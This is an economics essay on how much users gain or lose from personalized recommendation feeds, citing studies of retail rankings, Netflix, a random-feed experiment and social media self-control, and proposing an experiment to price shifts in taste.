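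The published figures for TikTok are $55 and $24. Donaldson's article gives $59 and $28, which match those in an earlier draft summarized in the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

### When personalization helps shoppers

The value of personalization is easiest to estimate in shops, because purchases show how people trade money against other things. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyzes a randomized experiment at a large online retailer. Shoppers who saw personalized rankings searched more and bought more than shoppers who saw products in order of overall sales.

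More purchases could mean that the retailer was promoting its most profitable products. Donnelly and colleagues therefore estimated a model of how people search and used it to infer what the retailer's ranking was designed to maximize. The ranking gave some weight to profit, but shoppers still gained substantially compared with the bestseller list. A system designed partly to make money from its users can therefore benefit both sides. However, the gains were uneven across shoppers, according to a summary in Uğurel and Yabe (2026), *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*.

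Sellers may respond to personalization by changing their prices. The economist Aaron Kaye estimated that personalized hotel rankings would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if prices stayed the same, but lower it by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion, once hotels adjusted their prices. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* gives a possible reason. If a ranking depends mostly on each shopper's tastes, a seller who cuts a price gains fewer extra sales from moving up the list, so pricing algorithms may set higher prices.

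An experiment that randomizes rankings across shoppers can easily miss this, because both groups usually face the same prices. So the gain that Donnelly and colleagues found doesn't show that shoppers would still be better off after every seller had adapted. Both the gain and the possible loss can occur without any change in people's tastes.

### Netflix and the value of a recommendation

Video feeds and streaming services don't charge for each item, so researchers can't use purchases to estimate what a good recommendation is worth in money. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) measured engagement instead in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million US Netflix users and about 7,000 titles, then estimated how much people would watch under other recommenders.

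| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| A method like the one Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

These estimates come from a model, not from a test that gave Netflix subscribers a random homepage. But the researchers checked the model against an experiment that showed some kinds of titles more often to some users and less often to others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

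The model also breaks down why someone who gets a recommendation is more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. About 51% of the difference exists because the person was more likely to watch it anyway, 42% because Netflix picked people on whom the recommendation has a larger effect, and 7% because of the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. Netflix's recommendations therefore seem to work mainly by finding the right people for each title, which is closer to Narayanan's account of recommenders than to Russell's.

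That doesn't rule out a change in tastes. In the model, a person's preferences vary with their viewing history because this improves its predictions. The model isn't designed to show whether watching one crime series makes someone like crime series more or only reveals that they already liked them.

Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, decline to make precise claims about how much users gain. They expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to users, but note that the benefit depends on why people watch more. A 16% fall in viewing could come with a much larger loss to users if the remaining programmes were also worse, or with no loss if people spent the time on something they enjoyed just as much.

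### A random feed for two million people

Uğurel and Yabe tested their recommender in a simulation, partly because they thought randomly withholding recommendations on a large scale would cause ethical and commercial problems. A company in India had already done something close to this. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a video platform similar to TikTok, which the paper calls TipTop. The platform gave a random 1% of its users, about two million people, randomly chosen posts instead of a personalized feed. Another six million kept the normal feed as a control group.

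Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35%. The number of posts people viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, so they seem to have moved on from each post more quickly. Most people apparently found the random posts less interesting. Time fell by about twice as much as the Netflix model predicts viewing would fall with random recommendations. The measures differ, but a larger effect makes sense because Netflix users can search for a film they have heard of, while someone scrolling through short videos depends almost entirely on the feed.

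Kalra mainly wanted to study posts that attacked India's Muslim minority. The random feed reduced the number of these posts people saw by 27% on average. Those who had previously seen the most saw about half as many, while those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 in the month instead of 10. People also became 18% more likely to share such a post when they saw one. Kalra takes this as a sign that people seek out what they already like, and models the results by assuming that their tastes are fixed.

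The users whose viewing fell most reported spending more time on other apps. The fall in use is therefore hard to interpret as a loss, since people lost very little if the substitute was almost as good. In Kleinberg's model, a person could even be better off with a duller feed because it triggers fewer impulses to continue. A random feed is also a poor baseline, since no company would choose to offer one. People probably gain less from personalization when the alternative is a decent feed without it, such as a list of popular posts.

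Asking users about individual posts avoids some of these problems. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to rate posts from the platform's engagement-based algorithm and from a chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them.

However, these ratings can't show how much money or time users would give up for a feed that followed them. Someone might slightly dislike ten angry political posts and be delighted by one message from an old friend, and an average rating wouldn't show whether the message made up for the posts. People may also give the answers they think they should.

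### Use that people would rather avoid

People can also value a service yet use it more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In an experiment, they temporarily paid some participants to use social media less and let some set limits on their own future use. The payments reduced use even after they ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The limits also reduced use substantially, which suggests that people had been using the apps more than they would have chosen in advance.

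The 31% comes from fitting an economic model to these results, and it is a share of time rather than of value. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a day on an app but would spend 69 with perfect self-control. The first minute is worth 2 cents more than anything else they could be doing, and this advantage shrinks steadily to zero at minute 69. After that, each minute leaves them slightly worse off.

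| Minutes | Net value to the user |
|---|---|
| 1–69 | +69 cents |
| 70–100 | −14 cents |
| Total | +55 cents |

The unwanted minutes are 31% of the total but cancel only about a fifth of the benefit, because most are only slightly worse than the alternative. The app is still worth using. If ad revenue is proportional to time, the company makes 45% more than it would from a user with perfect self-control. A small loss to the user can therefore bring in a lot of revenue, as in Hartline's example of a learner whose small mistakes are very profitable for someone else.

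This comes closer to extraction than the trap on college campuses, because users' weak self-control raises the company's revenue and lowers their own surplus. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the way companies design or train their feeds. People watched more television than they meant to even before it was personalized. Self-control problems also don't require a preference shift, since someone can wish they had stopped at minute 69 every evening for years without their tastes changing.

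### Comparing surplus with revenue

Meta's advertising revenue is about 18 cents per person per day, or about $5 over the four weeks the students were asked to price.

| Amount over four weeks | Estimate | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit Facebook alone | $100 (median) | US users in 2018 |
| Payment needed to quit TikTok alone | $55 (average) | US students in 2023 |
| Payment needed to quit Instagram alone | $47 (average) | US students in 2023 |
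| Value of TikTok against a campus shutdown | −$24 (average) | US students in 2023 |
| Value of Instagram against a campus shutdown | −$6 (average) | US students in 2023 |
| Meta's advertising revenue from all its apps | $5 (average) | Users worldwide in 2026 |

The figures in the last two rows aren't comparable, so they don't show that about $5 of the students' $6 loss went to Meta. They cover different people, years and sets of apps, and advertisers pay much more to reach Americans than to reach the average user. The revenue figure also leaves out Meta's costs.

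Better data on the same people wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the figures are totals and don't show how much surplus was transferred by shaping preferences. Students could lose $6 while Instagram earns $5 even if it has never altered anyone's tastes and the loss comes only from students' fear of missing out. The same figures could also arise if Instagram has spent years making students enjoy things they would once have found dull. To tell these histories apart, we would have to know what the revenue and the students' surplus would have been without the shaping.

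Kalra's experiment gives a rupee figure for the platform's side of such a comparison but not for the users' side, and it concerns personalization rather than shaping. People in the control group saw about 19 of the hostile posts a month, and the random feed removed about five of them. Kalra reports that the platform lost one rupee of advertising revenue for every 2.5 posts removed, so personalization seems to have been worth about 2 rupees per user per month to the platform, or two or three US cents. If users also lost something when the personalized feed disappeared, as the fall in use suggests, then personalization benefited both them and the platform, and the platform's 2 rupees didn't come at their expense.

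### Putting a price on a changed taste

None of these studies estimates the dollar value of a preference shift, and there doesn't seem to be a published study that does. The nearest result is that people would accept less money to give up Facebook after a randomly assigned four-week break from it. But the break could have lowered that amount by weakening a habit or by showing people that life without Facebook was better than they expected. The result also covers Facebook as a whole rather than the effect of its ranking on people's tastes.

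To study this, researchers would price particular kinds of content instead of the whole app. Before people joined a video service, researchers could use the student experiment's random-offer method to find out what each person would pay, or need to be paid, to watch an hour of documentaries or an hour of outrage videos from a fixed playlist. They would then run the experiment proposed earlier, with one group's feed optimized for immediate engagement and the other's for engagement over six months. Afterwards, participants would stop using their feeds and price the same playlists again, then once more several months later.

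In this invented example, a positive price is what people would pay to watch, and a negative price is what they would need to be paid to watch.

| One-hour playlist | Both groups before | Short-horizon group after | Long-horizon group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | +60 cents | +50 cents | −60 cents |
| Outrage videos | −60 cents | −50 cents | +60 cents |

The short-horizon group grew slightly tired of documentaries even without the long-horizon feed. Compared with that group, the long-horizon feed lowered the value users placed on an hour of documentaries by $1.10 and raised the value they placed on an hour of outrage content by the same amount. The researchers would still have to rule out changes in beliefs and habits before calling this a change in taste.

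They could then combine the prices with viewing records. Suppose the short-horizon group watches 30 minutes of documentaries a day and the long-horizon group watches 45 minutes of outrage. Compared with the short-horizon group, the long-horizon group is 75 cents a day worse off at the original prices, about 63 cents worse off at the prices the short-horizon group gave afterwards, and 75 cents better off at its own new prices. The company's records would show how much more it earned from the long-horizon group so, unusually, the company's gain and any loss to users would have the same cause. The choice among the three sets of prices would still depend on the welfare benchmark.

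After a pilot, researchers could also tell new participants at the start how earlier users' tastes had changed and ask how much they would need to be paid to accept the long-horizon feed. This would measure how people value the change before they undergo it.

The study would have to be large. The $20 ranges in the student experiment work out at 71 cents a day, about four times what Meta earns per person. Averaging over many people can give a more precise estimate, but people's valuations differ so much that small effects are hard to detect. If valuations typically varied by $70 between people, detecting a difference of $2 over four weeks would take about 19,000 people in each group. Measuring each person's prices beforehand would reduce this number. A university would struggle to recruit that many people for six months, but TipTop assigned two million to a random feed.

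Pricing fixed playlists would also keep the college trap out of the results. If researchers asked how much people would have to be paid to give up the whole app, the answer would partly reflect that their friends were still using it. The value someone places on an hour of documentaries depends much less, if at all, on whether their classmates are on TikTok.
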